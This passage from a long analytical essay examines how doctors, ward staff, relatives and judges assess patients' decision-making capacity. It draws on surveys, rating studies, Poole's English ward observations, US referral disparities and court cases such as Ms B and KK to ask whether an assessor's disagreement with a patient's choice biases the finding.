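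Another answer, which is harder to defend, came from 125 of the 763 doctors (16.4%). They said they would have to be personally convinced that assisted suicide was the patient's best option before they would find him capable. This is a plain example of the outcome approach. Some may have thought they were being asked when they would agree to help, which doctors may decide by their own conscience. The percentages for the three answers add up to more than 100, so some doctors must have chosen more than one. These doctors may have wanted the patient both to pass a test of ability and to make a choice they agreed with.

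A further analysis of the Swiss survey related doctors' standards to their personal values. Doctors who cared more about achievement, control over resources, their public image and not upsetting other people were more likely to require greater ability for riskier choices. Those who cared more about pleasure, obeying rules and the welfare of people in general were more likely to use the same standard whatever the risk. The link with public image fits the suggestion that fear of blame makes assessors more willing to override a dangerous refusal. But the researchers compared many kinds of value, so a few associations could have arisen by chance.

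The doctors also said how far their own values influenced their judgements of capacity. Lynøe, Helgesson and Juth (2018) report in *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* that about 26% answered "rather much" or "very much", 52% "rather little" and 22% not at all. The Swiss researchers took the last group to be unaware of an influence that affects everyone. They may be right, but a doctor who says his values make no difference could also be correct, and his answer alone isn't enough to tell.

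### How a value can pass for a fact

Lynøe and colleagues argue that personal values can change what a doctor believes about the facts, so he may sincerely but mistakenly think he is only reporting what he found. Their best example comes from Sweden, where from 1946 a woman could have an abortion on social grounds if two doctors believed her account of what having the baby would do to her life. Until 1964, doctors turned down a large majority of these requests. Over the next ten years the number of abortions rose steeply, although the legal test stayed the same until 1975.

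Officially the doctors were judging whether each woman was telling the truth. Lynøe and colleagues think it unlikely that Swedish women suddenly became more honest, and conclude that the doctors' attitudes to abortion had changed, which altered whom they believed. Unlike most surveys, this example involves real decisions made under a constant rule. But the women who came forward may also have changed, since those with strong cases who had previously given up may have tried again once word spread that doctors were saying yes. The example also concerns honesty, not capacity, though "she cannot weigh the risks" and "she is not telling the truth" both sound like observations and are hard to check.

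For *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues (2015) interviewed eight psychiatrists in the Stockholm area, who explained what they meant by capacity and described patients whose capacity they had doubted. Most of what they said matched the usual list of abilities, but some also judged capacity by the decision itself. One thought that asking for medication despite serious delusions was itself a sort of capacity. Another, speaking of patients with paranoid schizophrenia who reject care, said "I don't think they are competent."

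The psychiatrists made this inference only about psychiatric patients. One of them said that general medical patients who ignore their doctors' advice understand the consequences and do it anyway. The difference could be prejudice, but it could also be partly sound. Psychosis often damages the abilities needed for capacity, so a refusal by someone with paranoid delusions is better evidence of incapacity than a refusal by someone with high blood pressure. The inference goes wrong when the psychiatrist does not find out why the particular patient refused.

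With only eight participants, some of them recruited through others, the study cannot show how common the habit is among Swedish psychiatrists. Not all eight shared it, and one described a young woman who showed signs of serious illness and turned down antidepressants after a long discussion. He judged that she had capacity because she could weigh arguments and listen to other people. Swedish law may also have encouraged the psychiatrists to speak loosely about capacity. It lets them treat a patient who refuses care if she has a serious psychiatric disorder and an imperative need for care, so they seldom have to establish whether she can decide for herself.

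The psychiatrists interviewed by Kane and colleagues work under laws that do require this, and several thought their values affected where they set the threshold for finding that someone has capacity. One admitted to a much lower threshold than many colleagues, and put this down to valuing autonomy more than they did. Others mentioned fear of being sued or blamed. One warned how easy it is to "set the anchor pretty close to your own perspective". All had long experience and had agreed to discuss their hardest cases, so they were probably more alert to these dangers than the average assessor.

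In another of their cases, a man with constant pain from an old leg injury demanded an amputation, while his surgeon preferred to treat the leg without one. The psychiatrist thought that the man was giving enormous weight to winning the battle, but that he had always been like this, and found that he had capacity. The man had the operation and did very well, partly because he was determined to prove himself right.

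### Several assessors, one patient

If two assessors watch the same recording and reach different findings, the difference must come from the assessors. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease*, Marson (1997) had five experienced doctors watch videotaped capacity interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, without telling them who had the disease. The doctors agreed on 98% of their judgements of the healthy people but only 56% of their judgements of the patients.

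Some agreement would happen by luck. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Two doctors who each tossed a coin would agree half the time, so 56% agreement gives a kappa of about (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.12. Marson reports 0.14, which was not reliably different from zero. Whether a person with mild Alzheimer's disease was found to have capacity seems to have depended a great deal on which doctor watched the tape.

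In a second experiment, reported in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson, 2000), five doctors judged each patient against a series of specific legal standards before giving their own overall opinion. Their overall opinions agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Marson concludes that knowing specific legal standards can make doctors' judgements more consistent.

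That may be true, but the comparison is with an earlier study, not with doctors who judged the same tapes without the standards. The patients were also different. The 21 people with Alzheimer's disease included 11 at a moderate stage, whose incapacity was presumably easier to recognise. If the doctors still agreed on only 56% of judgements about the ten patients with mild disease, as before, but on 95% about the moderate ones, overall agreement would be (10 × 56 + 11 × 95) / 21, or about 76%, so the easier patients could account for the whole improvement.

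On the separate standards, the doctors agreed most (84%) on whether a patient had expressed a choice and least (67%) on whether she appreciated its consequences. The low figure is consistent with the suspicion that assessors' own opinions most easily influence findings on appreciation, though appreciation may simply be harder to judge from a videotape.

Assessors can agree closely about capacity. At the Maudsley Hospital in London, two researchers separately interviewed the same 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients, up to a week apart, using a structured interview and their own questions. They agreed about capacity in 91% of cases, a kappa of 0.82. A panel of three psychiatrists and a psychologist then read transcripts of the interviews. The panel agreed moderately with the first researcher when they had only the transcript (an average kappa of 0.60), and very well with the second when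 they also had a short summary of each patient's history (0.84). Some of the disagreement between assessors therefore comes from missing information, which is easier to fix than a difference in values. The researchers agreed less well with the clinical teams (0.51), which might be because the teams were involved in the patients' care or because they hadn't used the structured interview.

The high agreement figures may make the assessors' judgements look better than they were. Of the 127 patients whom the researchers approached, 39 refused to take part, and people who refuse an interview may well be the same people who disagree with their doctors. When the raters met afterwards to discuss the cases that had divided them, they acknowledged that they had probably been readier to find capacity in patients who agreed to treatment, though they had not set out to measure this. If they all shared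 this bias, it would not have lowered their agreement. Kappa cannot detect such correlated errors, which are mistakes that several assessors tend to make on the same cases.

Variation between assessors, or a bias they might share, could have causes other than their values. More direct evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which 110 clinicians with experience of capacity assessments read about two invented patients and judged whether each had capacity. Clinicians who put a patient's autonomy first were more likely to find capacity than those who put health and safety first. Differences between patients cannot explain this result, because the clinicians all read about the same two. But the researchers could not assign values at random, so clinicians who favour autonomy may also differ in other ways that affect their judgments. For example, experience in hospitals for military veterans also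 predicted the findings.

The clinicians were also more likely to find capacity when the description included the patient's values and preferences. Mrs Marsh's refusal makes more sense once the surgeon knows that she nursed her husband through two helpless years, and this result suggests that assessors who never ask about a patient's values will find incapacity more often. The added information may have made the assessments more accurate, because a choice that follows from long-held values is evidence of reasoning. Alternatively, a sympathetic story may make any patient seem more capable. The patients were invented, so nobody can say which assessments were correct.

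Assessors' professions may also matter. Some psychiatrists told Kane and colleagues that they thought doctors were more inclined than social workers to find incapacity in borderline cases, perhaps because doctors have seen the effects of untreated illness. According to Lawyers Weekly's *More training needed for judges around dementia and legal guardianship, study says*, Finnish doctors and judges could draw opposite conclusions about guardianship from similar symptoms of dementia, and also differed among themselves. *Guardianship determinations* (2021) uses invented cases to compare American professionals, and notes that lawyers make unofficial findings of capacity whenever they agree to change an older client's will.

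A patient's age may also bias assessors, and Urban, Sullivan and Purser (2024) tested for this with invented cases in *Age-bias in assessments of medical decision-making capacity*. The Swiss survey hints at such a bias, as about 45% of the doctors said they often or always examined capacity in more detail in healthy elderly people, compared with 40% for people with Alzheimer's disease. Hermann and colleagues caution that doctors may see more healthy elderly patients, and the question was too loosely worded to tell whether this explains the difference.

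### When the assessor sympathises

An assessor who agrees with a patient could make the opposite mistake and too readily find that the patient has capacity. The Swedish psychiatrist who gave a delusional patient credit for asking for medication may have made this mistake. The consequences are far more serious where doctors help psychiatric patients to die. According to *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* (van Veen, Widdershoven and colleagues, 2022), the Netherlands has allowed this since the 1990s if the patient has capacity and the suffering is unbearable and cannot be relieved.

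A Dutch doctor who performs euthanasia or assists a suicide must report it afterwards to a regional review committee. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, which examines nine Dutch cases from 2012 to 2016, quotes an earlier review of 66 psychiatric cases, which concluded that these requests often call for considerable judgement and that the committees generally defer to the doctor who performed the euthanasia. That doctor has both accepted that the patient has capacity and decided to help her die. If he accepted her capacity on thin evidence because he sympathised with her, a deferential committee might never find out.

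This shows an opportunity for bias, but not how often it occurs. Bosma, Mink and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide* that the committees publish only a selection of their cases. In all of these cases, the patient died. A doctor who turned a patient down because he doubted her capacity had no euthanasia to report, so researchers cannot use the published files to compare sympathetic doctors with sceptical ones. A doctor may also have assessed a patient thoroughly but written little about it.

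*Assisted death in eating disorders* raises a similar concern about the United States. Doctors can miss subtle incapacity in patients with complex psychiatric conditions, and in Oregon in 2022 they referred only three patients, fewer than 1%, for a psychiatric opinion before an assisted death. Of the forensic psychiatrists surveyed in 1997, 39% wanted such an opinion in every case. But Oregon's law does not require one for every patient, and a low referral rate would be reasonable if few of the patients had a mental disorder. Only reassessing patients who were not referred could show how many lacked capacity.

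Sympathetic assessors may be common in this field simply because psychiatrists who oppose assisted suicide decline to do the assessments. About 34% of the psychiatrists in the 1997 survey were opponents. If everyone who thought such assessments unethical declined to do them, opponents would make up only 39 of the remaining 217, or 18%. A patient who saw two psychiatrists drawn at random from that group would have about a one in three chance of meeting at least one opponent, compared with 57% if nobody had withdrawn. A psychiatrist who steps aside because of strong views protects the patient from that psychiatrist's bias, but if most of those who step aside hold the same view, the remaining assessors will lean the other way.

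### Attitudes, findings and the untested cause

These studies differ in whether assessors described their attitudes or judged somebody's capacity, and in what the researchers varied.

| Assessors | Attitudes or findings | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| US forensic psychiatrists, 1997 | Attitudes | Nothing |
| Swiss doctors in Hermann and colleagues | Attitudes | The patient's choice, but every doctor saw both versions |
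| Psychiatrists in Sjöstrand and colleagues and Kane and colleagues | Attitudes and remembered findings | Nothing |
| Doctors in Marson's second experiment | Findings on videotaped patients | Which legal standard applied |
| Maudsley raters | Findings on real patients | How much they knew of the patient's history |
| 110 clinicians, 2025 | Findings on invented patients | Whether they read about the patient's values |

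None of these studies isolates disagreement with the patient as the cause of a finding of incapacity. The Swiss chemotherapy question comes closest, but it presented acceptance and refusal side by side, which would encourage doctors who wanted to look consistent to treat them alike. Volicer and Ganzini (2003), in *Health professionals' views on standards for decision-making capacity*, sent a case of mild dementia to four groups of professionals. They studied which abilities the professionals thought important when such a person refuses treatment, but did not test whether the refusal changed the finding.

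The obvious experiment would show doctors a recorded interview with someone like Mrs Marsh. Half would see her accept the operation and half would see her refuse it, with everything else identical. If more of the second group found that she lacked capacity, her choice would be the cause of the difference. This would not prove bias, however, because an unusual choice is some evidence of incapacity and a dangerous one may justify a stricter standard.

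A better version would use a decision on which doctors are evenly split, such as whether to treat a condition with surgery or drugs when both are accepted treatments. Each doctor would first say which treatment he recommends. He would then watch the same patient give the same kind of answers and choose a treatment that the experimenters had assigned at random. Neither choice would be odd, and about half the doctors would disagree with each. If doctors who favour surgery found incapacity more often when the patient chose drugs, and doctors who favour drugs found it more often when the patient chose surgery, neither general strictness nor the oddness of the choice could explain the result. Each doctor might still think the treatment he rejected was more dangerous, but when the profession is evenly split, that belief is a weak reason to doubt a patient's capacity.

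Such an experiment would need a few hundred doctors. If 35% of doctors found incapacity when they agreed with the patient and 50% did when they disagreed, about 170 doctors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With the 110 clinicians in the 2025 experiment split into two groups, the gap would have had to be about 26 percentage points for the same chance of detection.

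Even then, the doctors would be judging a patient they would never have to treat. In the surveys and rating experiments, too, assessors did not go on to make the decision if they found the patient incapable, and they did not have to deal with her afterwards if she kept the right to refuse.

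## Capacity judgements on hospital wards and in families

The judgements in those experiments had no consequences for the patients. On a hospital ward, the staff who judge whether a patient can choose where to live must also arrange where she goes, and they may see her again within days if she falls at home.

For *Going home?* (Poole, Bond and colleagues, 2014), Marie Poole watched staff make these judgements on three wards in two hospitals in the north of England, over nine months in 2008 and 2009. She sat in on ward rounds and team meetings, read medical records, and talked to patients, relatives and staff. She followed 29 patients with dementia or another cognitive impairment, who all faced a question about where they would live after hospital. Where she could, she interviewed them again three months after they left. Her doctoral thesis, *Home or care?* (Poole, 2017), describes several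 of the same patients in more detail.

The Mental Capacity Act had been fully in force for less than a year when the fieldwork began, so some of what she saw may have been due to inexperience. But by 2014, Poole and colleagues had the impression that practice had not changed much.

### Who went home and who went into care

The staff concluded that 13 of the 29 patients had capacity to decide where to live and that 16 lacked it.

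| Staff's conclusion | Went home | Went into a care home | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has capacity (13 patients) | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Lacks capacity (16 patients) | 1 | 14 | 1 |

The staff judged that only one of the ten people who went home lacked capacity, and that only four of the 18 who went into care had it. They considered all four to be borderline cases.

One would expect a pattern like this even if every judgement had been correct. A patient who has capacity and wants to go home is entitled to go. People who lack capacity also tend to need more care, because dementia that damages the ability to weigh up a move often damages the ability to cook and take tablets too. The patients whom staff found capable averaged 20 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory, orientation and similar skills, while those found incapable averaged 15. Physical illness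 could also increase the need for care. Mr Coleman (the names are pseudonyms), whom staff found to lack capacity, wanted to go home to his wife, but after pneumonia he needed someone to turn him every four hours through the night to protect his skin.

Severity of dementia may not explain the whole pattern, however. The staff regarded 20 of the patients as borderline and found that ten of them had capacity. Six of those ten went home, compared with one of the ten found to lack it. The two groups' average test scores were not far apart, at about 19 and 16 respectively. The finding itself may have affected where patients went, since it determines whose wishes count. Or the staff may have chosen a destination first and then made the finding that fitted it. The figures are consistent with either explanation, and also with differences in care needs that a memory test doesn't measure.

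Poole's 29 patients are a poor guide to ordinary wards. Poole deliberately looked for a variety of situations, and hard cases seem to be overrepresented. One consultant estimated that about a third of patients were borderline, compared with 20 of the 29 in the study. All but one of the 29 were white British.

### How the staff reasoned

Observation can show something about the order in which people reasoned. Poole and colleagues report that ward teams were likely to find that a patient who disagreed with them lacked capacity. They base this conclusion on field notes and interviews, and give no count of how many patients agreed or disagreed. An earlier study they cite, by Mujic and colleagues, reached the same conclusion about older inpatients referred to psychiatrists.

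Some staff described the habit themselves. An occupational therapist told Poole that if a particular patient had asked to go home, the social worker would have questioned her capacity. A junior doctor took it as a sign that a patient lacked capacity when she "failed" a home visit, in which a therapist takes the patient home and watches how she manages. But a patient may know that she can't climb her stairs and still prefer to sleep in her armchair at home.

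A home visit can also provide proper evidence about capacity. Mrs Carter said she cooked all her own meals from fresh ingredients. In her own kitchen, she struggled to make a hot drink and couldn't work out how much water to put in the kettle. Her inability to make the drink did not show that she lacked capacity, but her mistaken belief about what she could do was relevant because she relied on it when she said she would manage.

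The written records rarely show which kind of reasoning the staff used. Poole and colleagues count 14 formally recorded assessments of capacity to decide where to live. In the thesis, Poole counts only ten with clear documentation and reports that the notes of ten other patients did not mention capacity, although the team had voiced doubts about all 29 patients. Emmett, Poole and colleagues (2013), drawing on the same wards and patients in *Homeward bound or bound for a home?*, concluded that staff said they knew the legal standards but did not routinely apply them.

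Even a completed form could be ambiguous. On Mrs Gardiner's form, the consultant described the decision she had to make as "To accept residential care." He recorded that she understood, remembered and weighed the information, and that she was afraid to live alone. A psychiatric nurse also saw her and noted that she could not retain information and would not have capacity that day. The wording on the form gives only one option, and a patient found able to accept care has not necessarily shown that she could have refused it. Mrs Gardiner eventually went home, and the staff considered that she had capacity, though only just.

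Consultants usually made the final judgement on capacity and also led the teams that planned where patients would go. An independent advocate reassessed only one patient's capacity, and agreed with the consultant.

### Mr Collier and Mr Saddler

Mr Collier was 74, lived alone and had come into hospital after a fall. His scores on the cognitive test ranged from 26 to 30 and averaged 28, the highest of the 27 patients who took it. When an occupational therapist began to give him the test again, he recited the answers before she had asked the questions. Mr Saddler was 92, had been living with his son, and scored 14. The staff found that Mr Saddler had capacity to decide where to live and that Mr Collier did not, and both men went into care.

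The test mostly measures things like whether someone knows the date and can remember a few words, so a person can score well and still be unable to weigh a danger, while someone with a poor memory may be clear about where he wants to live. Poole and colleagues do not record whether Mr Saddler wanted to go into a nursing home. If he did, the man who agreed to go passed the capacity assessment and the man who refused failed it, but that is a guess.

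A therapist who visited Mr Collier's house found so much dirt and clutter that it was hard to get around. This didn't bother him, and he turned down an offer to have it cleaned. When the social worker suggested carers or sheltered housing, he said perhaps next week, or not just yet. He lived mainly on microwaved burgers and sausages and went to his club three nights a week. The staff worried about his diet, his falls and his habit of smoking in bed, which could also endanger the neighbours.

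There is a reasonable case that he lacked capacity. Some brain damage impairs planning and judgement but leaves memory largely intact, so a test mainly of memory can miss it. A nurse tried to check for this with a word-naming exercise, but he gave two answers and asked whether she thought he was daft. He told the therapist that his daughter did the cleaning, though clearly nobody had cleaned for a very long time. If he believed that, he did not understand what he was going back to. The therapist also wondered whether poor eyesight kept him from seeing how bad the house had become. The staff thought he told everyone what they wanted to hear.

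Other evidence suggested that the patient had capacity. On 3 June 2009 the psychiatric nurse recorded that he accepted that he fell, could see the pros and cons of having carers, and had agreed to have them. She suggested trying him at home. For most of his stay, according to Poole, the staff had thought him capable of making an unwise decision. Then, at a team meeting on 22 June, the ward manager reported that the patient had liked the care homes he had visited but still wanted to go home. The registrar looked through the patient's notes and found an entry saying that he lacked capacity.

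On 1 July a consultant began a note by recording that "all agreed best interest equalled residential care". The consultant then wrote that Mr Collier was "dithering" but generally wanted to go home, had unrealistic views about how much help would be enough, and could not understand the issues or use and weigh them. Under the Act, his best interests become relevant only after someone has found that he lacks capacity. The order of sentences in a hurried note doesn't prove the order of the consultant's thoughts, and the consultant did at least address the legal test. But calling his views "unrealistic" meant predicting how he would cope with carers, and the nurse who had suggested trying him at home evidently thought that prediction less certain.

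The staff seem to have kept testing Mr Collier because he kept refusing. The social worker described having had "ten goes" at him. The old-age psychiatry team saw him more than once, and therapists tried a second cognitive test because they thought the first had failed to reveal his impairment. They may have been right, but each further attempt was another chance to find something wrong with him.

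He went into a care home on the other side of the city on what he understood to be a trial. Three months later he still wanted to go home and said he had been "tricked". A consultant had told him he could see how it went, and nobody had interviewed him about it since.

Mrs Friar, another borderline patient, is a better comparison with him than Mr Saddler is, because a home visit decided her case and his. She scored 15. Before her admission, a community worker had said her home was like a "madhouse", and the ward team doubted that anyone in the family could make a decision. The ward's occupational therapist then visited and found that her husband and son did the cooking and that the household worked well. After that, the staff treated Mrs Friar as having capacity without formally assessing it, and she went home as she wished. But the therapist told Poole that Mrs Friar probably did not understand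 the dangers of the cooker and the fire, and may not have had capacity to decide to go home.

The staff stopped asking whether Mrs Friar could decide once the visit had shown that she would be reasonably safe, but when Mr Collier's visit showed that he would not be, they kept asking until they found that he couldn't decide. It was probably right for Mrs Friar to go home, either as her own choice or in her best interests. But a standard for capacity that depends on the condition of the house is the outcome approach, which the Act was meant to replace.

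### What relatives think capacity is

Relatives can assess capacity under English law, and their accounts also influence doctors' conclusions. Poole and colleagues held a focus group with three family carers of people with dementia and two people from voluntary organisations that support carers. One carer defined capacity as being able to make a safe decision. A daughter said it meant taking into account everything a reasonable person would. Another carer said she could not take risks.

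The first definition implies that anyone who makes a dangerous choice lacks capacity. The daughter's definition is closer to the law, under which capacity also depends on whether a person can weigh what matters, but someone using it could easily confuse "what a reasonable person would consider" with "what a reasonable person would choose". Three carers can't represent carers in general, but their view is understandable because they would have to deal with a fall or a fire.

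When a patient and her family gave different accounts, the ward staff commonly believed the family, and they were often right to. Mrs Carter said that nobody came in to help her. Her daughter said that carers came three times a day with her medication, that two grandsons put out meals which she left uneaten, and that she was getting steadily thinner. The home visit confirmed the daughter's account. But the staff also disbelieved things that were true. A Mrs Butler told them that she was on a world cruise, and they took this for confusion. She was confused about where she was, but at a follow-up interview she and her daughter talked at length about a world tour they had made.

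A relative may also have her own reasons for wanting a particular outcome. Mrs Wright, who was 91, made it clear that she wanted to go home. Her daughter did not want her at the discharge meeting because she expected her mother to claim that she was managing perfectly well. At the meeting, the daughter described thirty years of strained relations and said that she could no longer provide the support her mother needed. As far as Poole could see, the social worker did not ask whose interests the daughter was speaking for. Staff found that Mrs Wright lacked capacity, and she went into residential care.

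Mrs Baker, who was 89, also lived alone and was just as determined to go home. Staff judged that she too lacked capacity, but her family was willing to help, and she became the only patient in the study to go home after a finding of incapacity. The difference between the two women's outcomes had less to do with their minds than with what their children could or would do. It is legitimate to consider family help when working out a person's best interests, but not when judging whether she can decide. A family that is exhausted or has money at stake may find it hard to keep the two questions apart.

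Doctors sometimes accept a family's account without seeing the patient. Pioltini, Mendes-Chiloff and colleagues interviewed 20 Brazilian doctors about a fictional 68-year-old widow in *Distinct attitudes of professionals from different medical specialties toward autonomy* (2010). She had struggled with cash machines and dates for three years, and had recently been mixing up salt and sugar and trying to wear her daughter's shoes. Two sons wanted a medical report on her condition, but the daughter who lived with her objected that they were after money.

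Twelve of the 20 doctors said that the woman was incapable of making decisions. Five wanted to examine her first to check what the daughter and the paid carer had reported, and three gave no opinion. The description also included a detailed history, a doctor's observation of memory loss and brain scans, so the twelve had more to rely on than the daughter's account. But the scans showed only general shrinkage, and the case did not describe the woman trying to make any particular decision. The doctors were also judging from a page of text, and some of them would presumably have examined a real patient. Four of the six psychiatrists and neurologists wanted to examine her and none of the four specialists in old age did, though with numbers this small the difference may mean nothing.

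### Who gets referred

In American hospitals, doctors who are unsure about a patient's capacity often ask a psychiatrist to assess it. *Racial Disparities in Psychiatric Decisional Capacity Consultations* covers all 181 such requests at one large city hospital in 2018 and 2019. In a quarter of them (46), the patient wanted to leave against medical advice, so at least those requests began with a disagreement.

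Black patients made up 18% of admissions but 43% of referrals. The study's counts can be turned into rates.

| Patients | Admissions | Referrals per 1,000 admissions | Share of referrals that ended in a finding of incapacity | Findings of incapacity per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32,212 | 1.5 | 27 of 49 (55%) | 0.8 |
| Hispanic | 12,448 | 3.7 | 25 of 46 (54%) | 2.0 |
| Black | 10,827 | 6.9 | 35 of 75 (47%) | 3.2 |

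Doctors referred Black patients to psychiatrists for capacity assessment about four and a half times as often as white patients. Among referred patients, race made no statistically significant difference to the psychiatrists' findings. The disparity in referrals therefore carried through, and psychiatrists found that Black patients lacked capacity nearly four times as often per admission as white patients.

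It is harder to say whether the choice was unfair. If doctors were referring Black patients on weaker grounds, we would expect the psychiatrists to find a smaller share of them incapable. They found 47% of Black patients and 55% of white patients incapable, a small difference in that direction that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and diagnosis, the researchers estimated that white patients had 1.6 times the odds of being found incapable, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.6 to 4.8. Even identical percentages would not have shown that the referrals were fair, since the psychiatrists might have shared the doctors' assumptions.

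The comparison of referrals with admissions also did not adjust for how ill the patients were. If Black patients at this hospital more often arrived with delirium or other conditions that cause confusion, they would have needed more referrals. Or doctors may have questioned the capacity of Black patients about as often as they should have, but overlooked incapacity in white patients. That would still be a bias, but the remedy would be to refer more white patients.

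A finding of incapacity did not always lead to treatment that the patient had refused. Of the 95 patients found to lack capacity, 67 had their treatment changed. In 16 of the other cases the doctors followed a plan in line with what the patient had wanted, and in five more a substitute decision-maker agreed with the patient. The American rule that someone other than the doctor decides therefore protected at least a few patients.

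### Patients who agree, and people left alone

A trainee in geriatric medicine told one of Poole and colleagues' focus groups that staff do not routinely assess whether "placid" patients, who don't object to going into care, have the capacity to agree: "we only assess their capacity if they don't." This is the same selective testing as in the invented hospital, but the trainee had worked with it in practice, and quickly added that it wasn't necessarily right.

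The American figures give some idea of how much incapacity could go unnoticed. The researchers cite estimates that 26% to 40% of medical inpatients lack capacity, yet doctors consulted psychiatrists about capacity in fewer than three in every thousand admissions. This gap overstates how much incapacity is missed, because treating doctors can recognise it without a psychiatrist, and the estimates come from other hospitals. But the gap is very large and consistent with research interviews that found more incapacity than clinicians did.

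A formal assessment found that Mrs MacVicar, one of the English patients, had capacity to decide to move into a nursing home. She then became more confused, and by the time she left, according to the occupational therapist, she often didn't know where she was and thought she was going to stay with her husband. One day she was content to go, and a few days later she believed she was going home. The therapist was certain that she no longer had capacity, but nobody assessed her again, and the plan went ahead. If she had been equally confused but insisted on going home, someone would very probably have reassessed her capacity.

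Mrs Porter also appears among the patients with capacity who went into care. Poole found no record of an assessment or of what Mrs Porter wanted. She was not at the meeting where her son proposed that she move into the home where his father lived. The staff had presumed she had capacity and then let other people decide for her. As a result, she had neither the right to choose that goes with capacity nor the inquiry into her best interests that goes with incapacity.

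Unlike assessors who test capacity only when a patient disagrees with the plan, Mrs Woodward-Jones's team questioned her agreement. She wanted to go home but could also see advantages in residential care, which her relatives favoured. The team worried that she was merely suggestible and reassessed her several times on a specialist ward. A consultant finally found that she lacked capacity.

The same neglect can also result in a patient going home. Mr Miner had Parkinson's disease, fell constantly and sometimes hallucinated. His physiotherapist doubted that he understood the danger of falling, but the consultant thought he did, and Mr Miner's wife was willing to look after him, so he went home without a formal assessment. The physiotherapist had earlier told the team that he was talking "gibberish" about judges and a trial. At his discharge meeting, he explained that he felt as if he were on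 trial, with the staff deciding whether he could go home. She realised that he had understood the purpose of the meeting fairly well, but still doubted that he understood the risk of falls. The consultant may have been right, but nobody tested Mr Miner's understanding of that risk, because nobody with the authority to insist on an assessment disagreed with the plan.

Outside hospital, there may be no one overseeing capacity judgements. The House of Lords committee that reviewed the Mental Capacity Act reported in 2014 that many people working in care misunderstood the presumption of capacity. They sometimes used it to justify not intervening or to excuse poor care, which left vulnerable adults at risk of harm. Some did not know how to apply the presumption, while the committee thought others were deliberately misusing it to avoid responsibility. Twelve years later, Haringey council made a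 similar mistake when it tried to assess a man's care needs without assessing his capacity.

The committee also criticised the paternalism and aversion to risk that stop people from making unwise decisions. The two complaints are compatible, because staff who start from the result they want will question a person's capacity when that person stands in the way, and presume it when a finding of incapacity would oblige them to act. Mr Collier's team needed to free a bed, and he was at risk of burning his house down, so they investigated him for weeks. If he had been at home and refusing help, a service with no bed to free might have recorded that he had made a lifestyle choice.

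An outsider can't always tell which mistake an assessor has made, or whether there was one. A nurse in the focus group knew of a woman who had passed a capacity assessment but whose care was so precarious that the nurse thought it "not in the least bit safe". The assessor had seen her once, briefly. The nurse accepted that the woman had capacity at that moment, but thought the assessor would have formed a different picture by knowing her for longer. The assessor may have missed a difficulty that shows only over weeks, and so left the woman without protection she needed. Or the woman may have understood the risks and preferred them to a care home.

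## Whether capacity can be judged apart from the choice

The nurse who thought a woman's care was unsafe could not tell whether the woman had failed to weigh the danger or had weighed it and accepted it. Judges occasionally have to decide which is true. In four well-known cases, they upheld a refusal that a hospital, a council or psychiatrists had resisted.

### Four people who won in court

In February 2001, Ms B had a bleed in her spinal cord that left her paralysed from the neck down and unable to breathe without a ventilator. She asked her doctors to switch it off. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust*, Butler-Sloss (2002) recounts that two of the hospital's psychiatrists assessed her that April and found that she had capacity. Staff agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. Then one psychiatrist changed her report to say that Ms B lacked capacity, the other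 changed his to agree, and the staff called off the preparations. Nobody in court challenged these changes, so the judge never decided whether the first or second reports were right.

In August an independent psychiatrist found that Ms B had capacity, and the hospital accepted this. But her doctors still would not switch off her ventilator. One of them felt that doing so would amount to killing her. The doctors offered instead to turn the ventilator down over about three weeks. Ms B refused because she expected to die slowly and painfully of an infection with this approach.

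At the hearing, both anaesthetists treating her accepted that she could decide. The hospital's barrister argued that she might not be able to, because intensive care could have clouded her judgement, she had seemed to waver, and she had never tried a spinal rehabilitation unit. A surgeon who specialised in spinal injuries said that patients who ask to die soon after an injury often change their minds, and that she might need up to two years to gain the experience for an informed decision. His point about other patients deserved some weight, though his study included nobody who still needed a ventilator when they were discharged. The judge thought it unrealistic to make such experience a test of capacity, since people have to make grave decisions without having lived through the consequences.

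Ms B told the judge that she had agreed to try rehabilitation while the hospital regarded her as lacking capacity and would not let her choose anything else. Once she had a choice, she refused rehabilitation. The finding of incapacity had therefore led to some of the wavering that the barrister later cited as a reason to doubt her capacity.

Dr Sensky, a psychiatrist who gave independent evidence, said the clinicians had started from Ms B's decision rather than her ability to make it. Ms B thought life on a ventilator was worse than death and the clinicians did not, but nobody had recognised this early on as a clash of values. Butler-Sloss accepted his assessment and found that Ms B had capacity. According to The Independent's *Miss B*, the judge ruled that the treatment had been an unlawful trespass and awarded £100 in damages.

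In the second case, officials had moved a woman known as KK to a care home against her wishes. Mental Health Law Online's *Re KK; CC v KK* (2012) records that the experts unanimously thought she lacked capacity to decide about her home and her care, but Mr Justice Baker disagreed after hearing her give evidence. One of his reasons was that nobody had told her in detail what care she could have at home. The experts had therefore assessed her ability to weigh options that nobody had fully explained to her.

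Baker also gave a warning that lawyers still cite, which 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* reproduces. He wrote that everyone who helps such a person, including the judge, may feel "drawn towards an outcome that is more protective" and so fail to assess capacity in a detached way. He added that a judge must be just as careful about sympathy for a person's wish to go home. A judge does not need to free a bed or defend a treatment plan, so the pull Baker described must come from concern for the person, and it would remain even if an assessor had no private interest in the decision.

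The third case concerned C, a 50-year-old mother of three. According to *Mike Horne and Katie Gollop appear in King's College Hospital v C* (Serjeants' Inn Chambers, 2015), she had survived a paracetamol overdose with severe kidney failure and refused further dialysis after eight weeks. The hospital asked the court to authorise dialysis, by force if necessary. Its doctors said she had a personality disorder and could not make the decision. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, MacDonald (2015) called the case finely balanced and found that the hospital had not proved she was unable to decide.

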